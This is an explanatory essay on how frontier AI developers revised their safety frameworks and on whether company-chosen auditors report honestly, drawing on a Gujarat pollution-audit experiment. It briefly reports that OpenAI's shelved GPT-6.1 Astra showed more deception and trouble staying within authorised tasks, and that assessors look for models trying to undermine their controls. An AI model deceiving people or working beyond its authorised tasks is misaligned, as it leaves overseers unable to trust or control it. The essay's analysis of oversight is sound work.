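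Four days later, OpenAI gave a reason for faster testing in a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study, but it doesn't have to. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this framework.

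The explanation may well be right, since a good automated test could find in a day what took people weeks in 2023. But the framework sets no minimum number of days or tester-hours, so OpenAI could give its testers three days and still comply. The release gate whose testing shrank from six weeks to one had the same weakness in its design.

An audit might still have helped. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". An auditor would start by listing the promises and asking who carries out each one.

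### Rules that depend on rivals

The same framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

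Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 85% and still stop a larger share of attempts than the rival. If 100 attackers were all already using the rival's model, 20 would succeed before and after the change. But if 50 of them could use only OpenAI's model and the other 50 used the rival's, the expected number of successes would rise from 10.5 to 17.5. An auditor could easily check whether OpenAI had announced the change, but would need to know which models attackers use to judge its effect on overall risk.

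Other developers have similar rules. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also allowed weaker safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. When developers measure themselves against one another, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them. But a developer with fixed standards may fall behind rivals that have none.

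Google DeepMind also made one of its thresholds harder to audit. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. An auditor could have tested the company's conduct against a doubling, but would now have to guess what counts as substantial. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

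In April 2025, OpenAI removed from its safety framework the tracking of whether models could persuade or manipulate people on a dangerous scale, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. An auditor using the new framework would have no reason to ask for the earlier persuasion tests.

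### Meta's automated reviews

For years, human reviewers had to approve new features before Meta's product teams could release them to billions of users. They checked, for example, whether a feature might harm children or violate users' privacy. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met these requirements. Humans would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but not by default.

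Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions and was automating only low-risk ones. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and that people still controlled the process. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

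Zvika Krieger, who ran responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so a team that gains from an early launch can often decide whether to invite a reviewer who might delay it. An auditor could report this as a design weakness. Meta responds that it audits the automated decisions, which could be a good safeguard if people recheck enough of them and can stop a launch.

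### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than most developers in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy:

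- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- **The political climate was against regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.
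- **One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

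The argument about rivals is serious, since a pause by one company may do little good if the others keep going. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay a model that passes its threshold for AI-accelerated research when a delay is needed to contain catastrophic risk. It also promises to match its rivals' safety if every rival with such a model has strong protections. The promise it gave up covered the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is when a careful company would lose most by stopping.

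Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its rules, because it had always reserved the right to amend the policy.

Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard it calls ASL-3 so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It lowered the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, when it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

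### Models that developers held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the Wall Street Journal also reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

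This is much better evidence than a year of releases in which every model passed, because a model failed shortly before its launch date and OpenAI did not launch it. An auditor could confirm this from the test results, the release schedule and the deployment log. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model failed narrowly or if the problem would take a year to fix. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers did not wait long. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could also have accepted the remaining risk and launched, possibly without breaking any rule.

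Anthropic's delay in November followed a more complicated series of events. On 10 November, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy counts the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

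Anthropic had reworded this threshold in April and again on 8 July. The July version made clear that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July already met the threshold. Four months after the July rewording, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, though it could have waited for firmer evidence. That fits its explanation that the threshold had been hard to define better than it fits what an outsider might suspect, that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid meeting the threshold.

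*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and on 10 November it added the statement about the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

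Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to pause. The policy instead lists work such as ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development, and better attacks on its own filters. Anthropic had already finished the work on attacks on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The policy also requires an outside review when a risk report has important redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold. This requirement may not apply yet, because the November statement was about future models.

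On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps by the company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay gives researchers time to develop protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei may extend it in January.

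News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. An auditor would need to know which it was, because a company that delays only the release can keep using the model in-house.

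The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

### What an audit would have recorded

The table shows what happened to the control in each case and whether an audit against the company's own framework would have found a deviation.

| Case | What happened to the control | Would the audit record a deviation? |
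|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens its tests, 2025 | Weak design: no minimum time or depth | Probably not, if staff ran the required tests |
| OpenAI adds the clause on rivals, 2025 | Criteria changed | No, unless OpenAI used the clause without meeting its conditions |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, 2025 | Criteria changed | No |
| Google DeepMind allows comparisons with rivals, 2025 | Criteria changed | No |
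| Meta plans to automate product reviews, 2025 | Weak design: the product team often decides whether a person reviews its work | No; its framework for catastrophic risks does not cover these reviews |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 2025 | Criteria changed | No, though the previous version might have produced one |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Criteria changed | No |
| Anthropic rewords its research threshold, 2026 | Criteria changed | No |
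| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The control operated | No |
| Anthropic delays its next model, 2026 | No control appears to have required the delay | No, and probably not if it had gone ahead |

There is no good public evidence in any of these cases that a control failed to operate, which is the kind of failure auditors find most easily. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, after the company had promised to share test results, is a better candidate for this kind of failure. There may be many more that outsiders don't know about, because they can read a published policy but rarely see the records of whether staff followed it.

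A developer that openly lowers its own standard can remain compliant with it. Suppose a company requires four weeks of testing in 2026 and tests every model for four weeks. In January 2027 it cuts the requirement to one week and tests every model for one week. The audit reports for both years are clean. If the company had kept the old rule and tested for three weeks, the second report would list an exception for every model, even though the company would have tested each one three times as long.

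Anthropic's yearly outside review would not solve this problem, because it covers only procedure. The reviewer could check that the board had approved a change and that Anthropic had published it on time, but would not have to say whether the change made anyone less safe.

### Whether publishing the change is enough

A company can reply that changing a policy publicly and giving reasons is honest, and lets critics judge the change for themselves. Anthropic has a good case here, because its policy page keeps earlier versions and marks what changed in each recent one. Stelling and colleagues also contrast its detailed explanation in February with the unexplained changes at other companies. If every revision counted as a breach, developers would also promise less at the start or keep rules they knew were outdated.

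Publication lets readers see a weaker promise, but they cannot check all the reasons for it. An outsider cannot tell, for example, whether few employees could have stolen an Anthropic model in May 2025. Customers or regulators might also learn about a weaker safeguard only after the company has started to rely on it, because Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect and Illinois will give developers 30 days to publish theirs.

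A promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when the company would rather continue, and publication does not preserve that benefit either. If a company can withdraw the promise whenever a rival gets close, outsiders should give the promise little weight in predicting what the company will do at that point.

Standards written by outsiders would help because the company could not lower them by itself. Meta is a partial example. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required the company to conduct privacy reviews. Meta could automate the reviews but presumably not abolish them. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data in the European Union, where platform law is stricter, would stay with Meta's European headquarters.

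OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses computing thresholds set by law. The company can redefine severe harm in its own framework, but it cannot change those thresholds. Legal duties may also lead companies to disclose more. The fullest public account of the threshold decision appeared in Anthropic's securities filing, possibly because companies can face legal action for misleading investors.

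A law that only requires developers to follow their own frameworks can make the problem worse. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. An outside standard needs requirements of its own, such as a minimum depth of testing or a notice period before a developer weakens a safeguard.

Outside standards also have drawbacks. Legislators could write a test into law that soon becomes useless, or set a minimum so low that careful companies relax. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard existed even for what a rigorous AI audit involves. In the meantime, for a year after a company changes its rules, auditors could also test it against the previous version and list what would have been a deviation. The company could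 still change its rules, but readers would see what the change had allowed it to do.

### Telling pressure from new knowledge

Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, along with what it had learned about the limits of testing. Ambiguous test results could justify rewriting a threshold, but they do not explain why a company should stop promising to pause once it is sure that a model is dangerous.

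Whether a company tightened or loosened its rules can help show why it changed them. New knowledge should sometimes lead a company to tighten its rules, whereas competition will mostly lead it to loosen them. Anthropic's list of changes includes both tightening and loosening. It tightened its rules in April 2026, for example, by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But counting the changes would mislead if the company tightened ten minor rules and loosened one that mattered.

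Internal records would be more informative. An auditor could look for the first draft of the 2025 security change and ask who proposed it. A threat analysis written by the security team months earlier would support Anthropic's explanation. If the first draft came after staff realised they could not meet the old standard before the launch, pressure would be the more likely cause.

Some of the explanations for the shorter schedule can be tested directly. To check whether better tools explain it, OpenAI could run its current tests on the original GPT-4 and count how many of the problems that testers found over six months turn up within a week. The tests should exclude cases that OpenAI wrote after learning about those problems. If the tests found nearly all of the problems, better tools would be a good explanation.

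Meta could give human reviewers 300 randomly chosen projects that its system had approved, without showing them the system's decisions. If the reviewers would have stopped none of them, they would probably have stopped fewer than 1% of all the projects the system approved. The sample might still miss the few most dangerous projects.

If competition was the obstacle, as Anthropic argues, the company should be willing to restore its promise to pause once its main rivals accept the same duty, by law or by agreement. Anthropic could write that condition into its policy now, and an auditor could later check whether the company had followed it.

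## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the audited company report what they find

An auditor who finds that a developer broke its rules may leave that out of the report, because the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

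Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to pay for a yearly audit. At most of these plants, a private firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that files a false report can lose its certificate.

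*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Together with the board, the researchers changed the arrangement for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473:

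- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

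The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges visit some of these plants too, again without warning.

At the plants that chose their own auditors, the audit reports were badly wrong. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

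Across all the pollutants, about 29 readings in 100 falsely showed that the plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 80%, to about five in 100.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid them than at plants that had hired them. The new arrangement therefore worked by changing what auditors gained from honesty, without the board having to find more honest auditors.

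About six months after the last audit, the plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

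Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. When a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time. When pollution was below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports made plants cleaner mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. An honest report on an AI developer may likewise change little if nobody acts on it.

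The researchers tested all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

Gujarat adopted much of the arrangement across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them. Plants pay a fixed price. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, academic auditors recheck the auditors' work. Neither organisation lists the accuracy bonus among the features of the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people rechecking the audits might start colluding with the auditors.

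### What carries over to AI

Auditors hired by the company they audit don't always behave as they did in Gujarat. Large online platforms in Europe choose and pay their auditors, but most still received negative overall opinions under the Digital Services Act. Those reports are public, and the European Commission was investigating some of the same platforms. In Gujarat, the board believed the audits were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

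An auditor with a valuable reputation also has more to lose from a false report. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

Credit ratings provide some further evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues conclude that reputation helps, especially where a few large firms dominate, but isn't enough without a regulator watching.

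AI has only a few prominent auditors and no comparable regulator. The shortage of auditors also makes Gujarat's random assignment harder to copy. The researchers there could draw on dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to take part than the experiment needed. Among AI auditors, METR already has a team at Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI as well. A random draw from such a short list would often select the auditor the company would have picked anyway.

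Developers can influence auditors through access as well as money. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it can't examine unpublished evidence unless Anthropic grants it access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose its access, and then it couldn't do the work that makes its opinion worth reading. Paying auditors from a central pool of fees wouldn't solve this problem unless developers also had to give access to whichever auditors the pool paid.

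Rechecking an AI audit is also harder than it was in Gujarat, where two teams with the same equipment could measure the same chimney ten days apart. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. If two evaluators disagree about how often a model deceives its users, they may simply have used different prompts. A bonus for matching the second team's result could then reward evaluators for copying the usual method, including whatever it misses.

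Some AI evidence is easier to recheck than smoke, though. A developer can store the exact model that the auditor tested and the log of who approved its release, and a second team could examine both a year later. Rechecks like Gujarat's could therefore work now for findings about whether staff carried out a control, but evaluators would have to agree on better tests before rechecks could work for findings about how dangerous a model is.

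### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Even an auditor who wants to report everything may not be allowed to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), these sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

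The companies worried that an embedded evaluator might see how a developer trains its models and later take that knowledge to a rival. The two sides discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time.

Both companies disputed that they wanted to edit the findings. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It said it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

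These concerns are reasonable, since a new evaluator could misread a test result, and a report that described an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed period for repairs, after which the evaluator may publish regardless, would address the security concern without giving the company a veto.

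Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same information can be both a secret and evidence of danger. How fast a developer's unreleased models are improving, for example, is useful both to its rivals and to anyone trying to judge the risk. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A company that decides for itself what counts as a secret could remove the most damaging evidence and sincerely believe it had kept its promise.

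The talks ended with agreements that let evaluators publish their conclusions but allowed developers to withhold some of the evidence. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and METR's assessment three weeks later had to omit most of its most informative evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.

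*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

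The rule about employees could matter a great deal for evidence of pressure on staff. If a manager tells a tester in a corridor to stop testing early, and no document records the conversation, Apollo can't report the tester's account unless OpenAI confirms it. The rule protects the company from rumour and may keep evaluators from publishing one employee's mistake as fact. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the kind of finding that most often depends on interviews.

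Apollo's right to describe these limits is a partial remedy, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the pilot. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined to confirm four findings, a board or a regulator would know where to ask questions. If Apollo had to stay silent about the refusals too, readers couldn't distinguish a company with nothing to hide from one that had blocked every finding.

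Critics also objected to how little access OpenAI gave. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. The first reports will make it clearer how restrictive the terms are in practice.

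### Who counts as independent

The White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Desai points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm to audit controls that the firm itself helped design, and the two might agree on a narrow scope.

Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from the accreditation she recommends, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. She is also fairly even-handed about her profession, arguing that assurance firms know how to examine controls, that technical evaluators know how models behave, and that neither kind of experience qualifies someone to judge everything.

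Evaluators described as "independent" can depend on the developer in different ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In its October announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm could survive losing one client, while a small nonprofit that takes no fee may depend much more on the developer's goodwill because its research needs access to the models.

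Goodfire's role at OpenAI is different again, because it will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a firm that might receive another such offer has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses.

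Mowshowitz says OpenAI presented these four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds that plausible. It is hard to disagree, because the accord's wording would count both a six-week review of one set of tests and a year-long audit of every safety control as work by an outside evaluator. Two rules would remove much of the doubt about whether auditors paid by the developer report what they find. Nobody could audit a control they helped to build, and every report would have to disclose all payments, free services and job offers from the developer. Such rules are evidently practical, since OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its terms for assessors.

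### Comparing the remedies

Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported some of the laws. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor from 2028. California and Virginia are working out who may serve as one. The table compares these laws with three stronger remedies and gives the legal position as the group described it on 28 October 2026.

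| Remedy | What it changes | Legal status for AI | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for auditors | Enacted; the groups still have to write the standards | The developer can still choose the most lenient auditor who meets them |
| A register | California's AB 1405 sets up a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit | Enacted | A registered auditor may still depend on the developer |
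| Licensing | Virginia's HB 797 has a legislative commission study licensing and recommend a law | Enacted, but only as a study; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 | Nobody needs a Virginia licence yet |
| Public auditors | Government staff carry out the audit | Not part of these laws; Illinois relies on private auditors | Governments may lack money and expertise |
| Pooled fees | Developers pay into a fund, and the fund pays the auditor | Not part of these laws | The developer may still choose the auditor and control access |
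| Assigned auditors | An outside body picks the auditor | Not part of these laws | There are few auditors to assign |

The California and Virginia laws mostly deal with competence. They could keep out firms that know nothing about AI and let a regulator remove an auditor from the register after a bad audit. But Gujarat already certified its auditors and threatened to remove dishonest ones, and they still submitted false readings on a large scale. A register does much more good if someone rechecks the auditors' work.

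Choosing the auditor gives a company an advantage even if every auditor is competent and honest. Suppose a release gate has a flaw that 30% of such auditors would judge acceptable. If an outside body assigns an auditor at random, the gate has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can talk to three auditors first and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Putting the auditors on a register or paying them from a pool wouldn't change this if the company still made the choice.

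Public auditors avoid both problems, since the company neither selects nor pays them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in many industries and found that public and private auditors are both common. For example, government inspectors visit American nursing homes, while private firms test children's toys. Because their budgets are limited, public inspectors are more likely to respond to complaints or signs of risk than to visit everyone.

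Public testers can also miss what nobody has told them to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition software for years before it measured how error rates differed between racial groups. In 2019, after outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues add that the Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own test data to assess medical devices that use AI. A public auditor of frontier AI would end up checking the developer's tests unless it had enough staff and computing power to run its own.

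Pooled fees and assigned auditors look like the better option for the next few years because they would use existing private evaluators. The cost would be manageable. At $1 million per moderately deep audit, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, auditing the six companies in the accord would cost $6 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would bring the total to $7.2 million, or $1.2 million per company.

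Assignment would need some changes to suit AI. An evaluator takes months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of time or money. The assigning body would also have to rule out evaluators with a conflict of interest, which might leave only one or two candidates. Developers could reasonably ask to reject an evaluator with poor security, but they should have to give the assigning body their reason in writing. Otherwise, they could reject every strict evaluator.

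3ie attributes the Gujarat reform partly to broad agreement among the regulator, the plants and the auditors that the old system wasn't working, and AI may lack such agreement. Anthropic's preference for pooled or government funding is a start, but a voluntary pool would be much less useful if companies could withdraw after a bad report, so a law would have to require them to pay.

### What would settle which remedy works

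The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor and who paid. A trial with AI developers could separate the two effects. Suppose several developers put forward 60 controls that leave good records, such as release gates and approval rules. An outside body would assign auditors to 30 of them at random, and the developers would choose auditors for the rest. All the auditors would get the same fee from the same pool. Later, a second team would re-examine every control without knowing who had picked the first auditor.

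If the second team found that nine of the 30 auditors chosen by developers and only two of the 30 assigned auditors had wrongly passed a control, the false-pass rates would be close to those in Gujarat. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so it would be fairly good evidence for assigning auditors. If both groups did equally well, supporters of pooled fees could argue that developers may as well keep choosing their auditors. A second trial could then assign all the auditors and vary who pays them.

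The trial would probably understate the problem, because auditors who expect a recheck take more care. In Gujarat, there were signs that a recent recheck made an audit firm report more accurately at plants that had hired it, though not at plants with assigned auditors. But if rechecks alone made company-chosen auditors reliable, that would be very useful to know, since rechecks are easier to introduce than assigned auditors.

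Once auditors have joined California's register, a second team could make a cheaper comparison by rechecking some of their reports and some by unregistered firms in other states. If the registered firms' findings held up no better, the register would only be checking that firms can complete the paperwork. The comparison would need to account for the possibility that better firms register first.

An experiment could also test the value of full publication rights. Independent experts could agree to keep a developer's secrets, and a neutral organiser could give half of them an evaluator's full report and the other half the redacted one. Each expert would estimate the risk and say how confident they were. If the two groups gave similar answers, the redactions would have made little difference to readers' judgement of the risk. If the experts with the full report were far more worried, the developer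 would struggle to argue that it had removed only trade secrets. METR's November assessment of Anthropic would be a good report to start with, because METR has already recorded which evidence it had to leave out.
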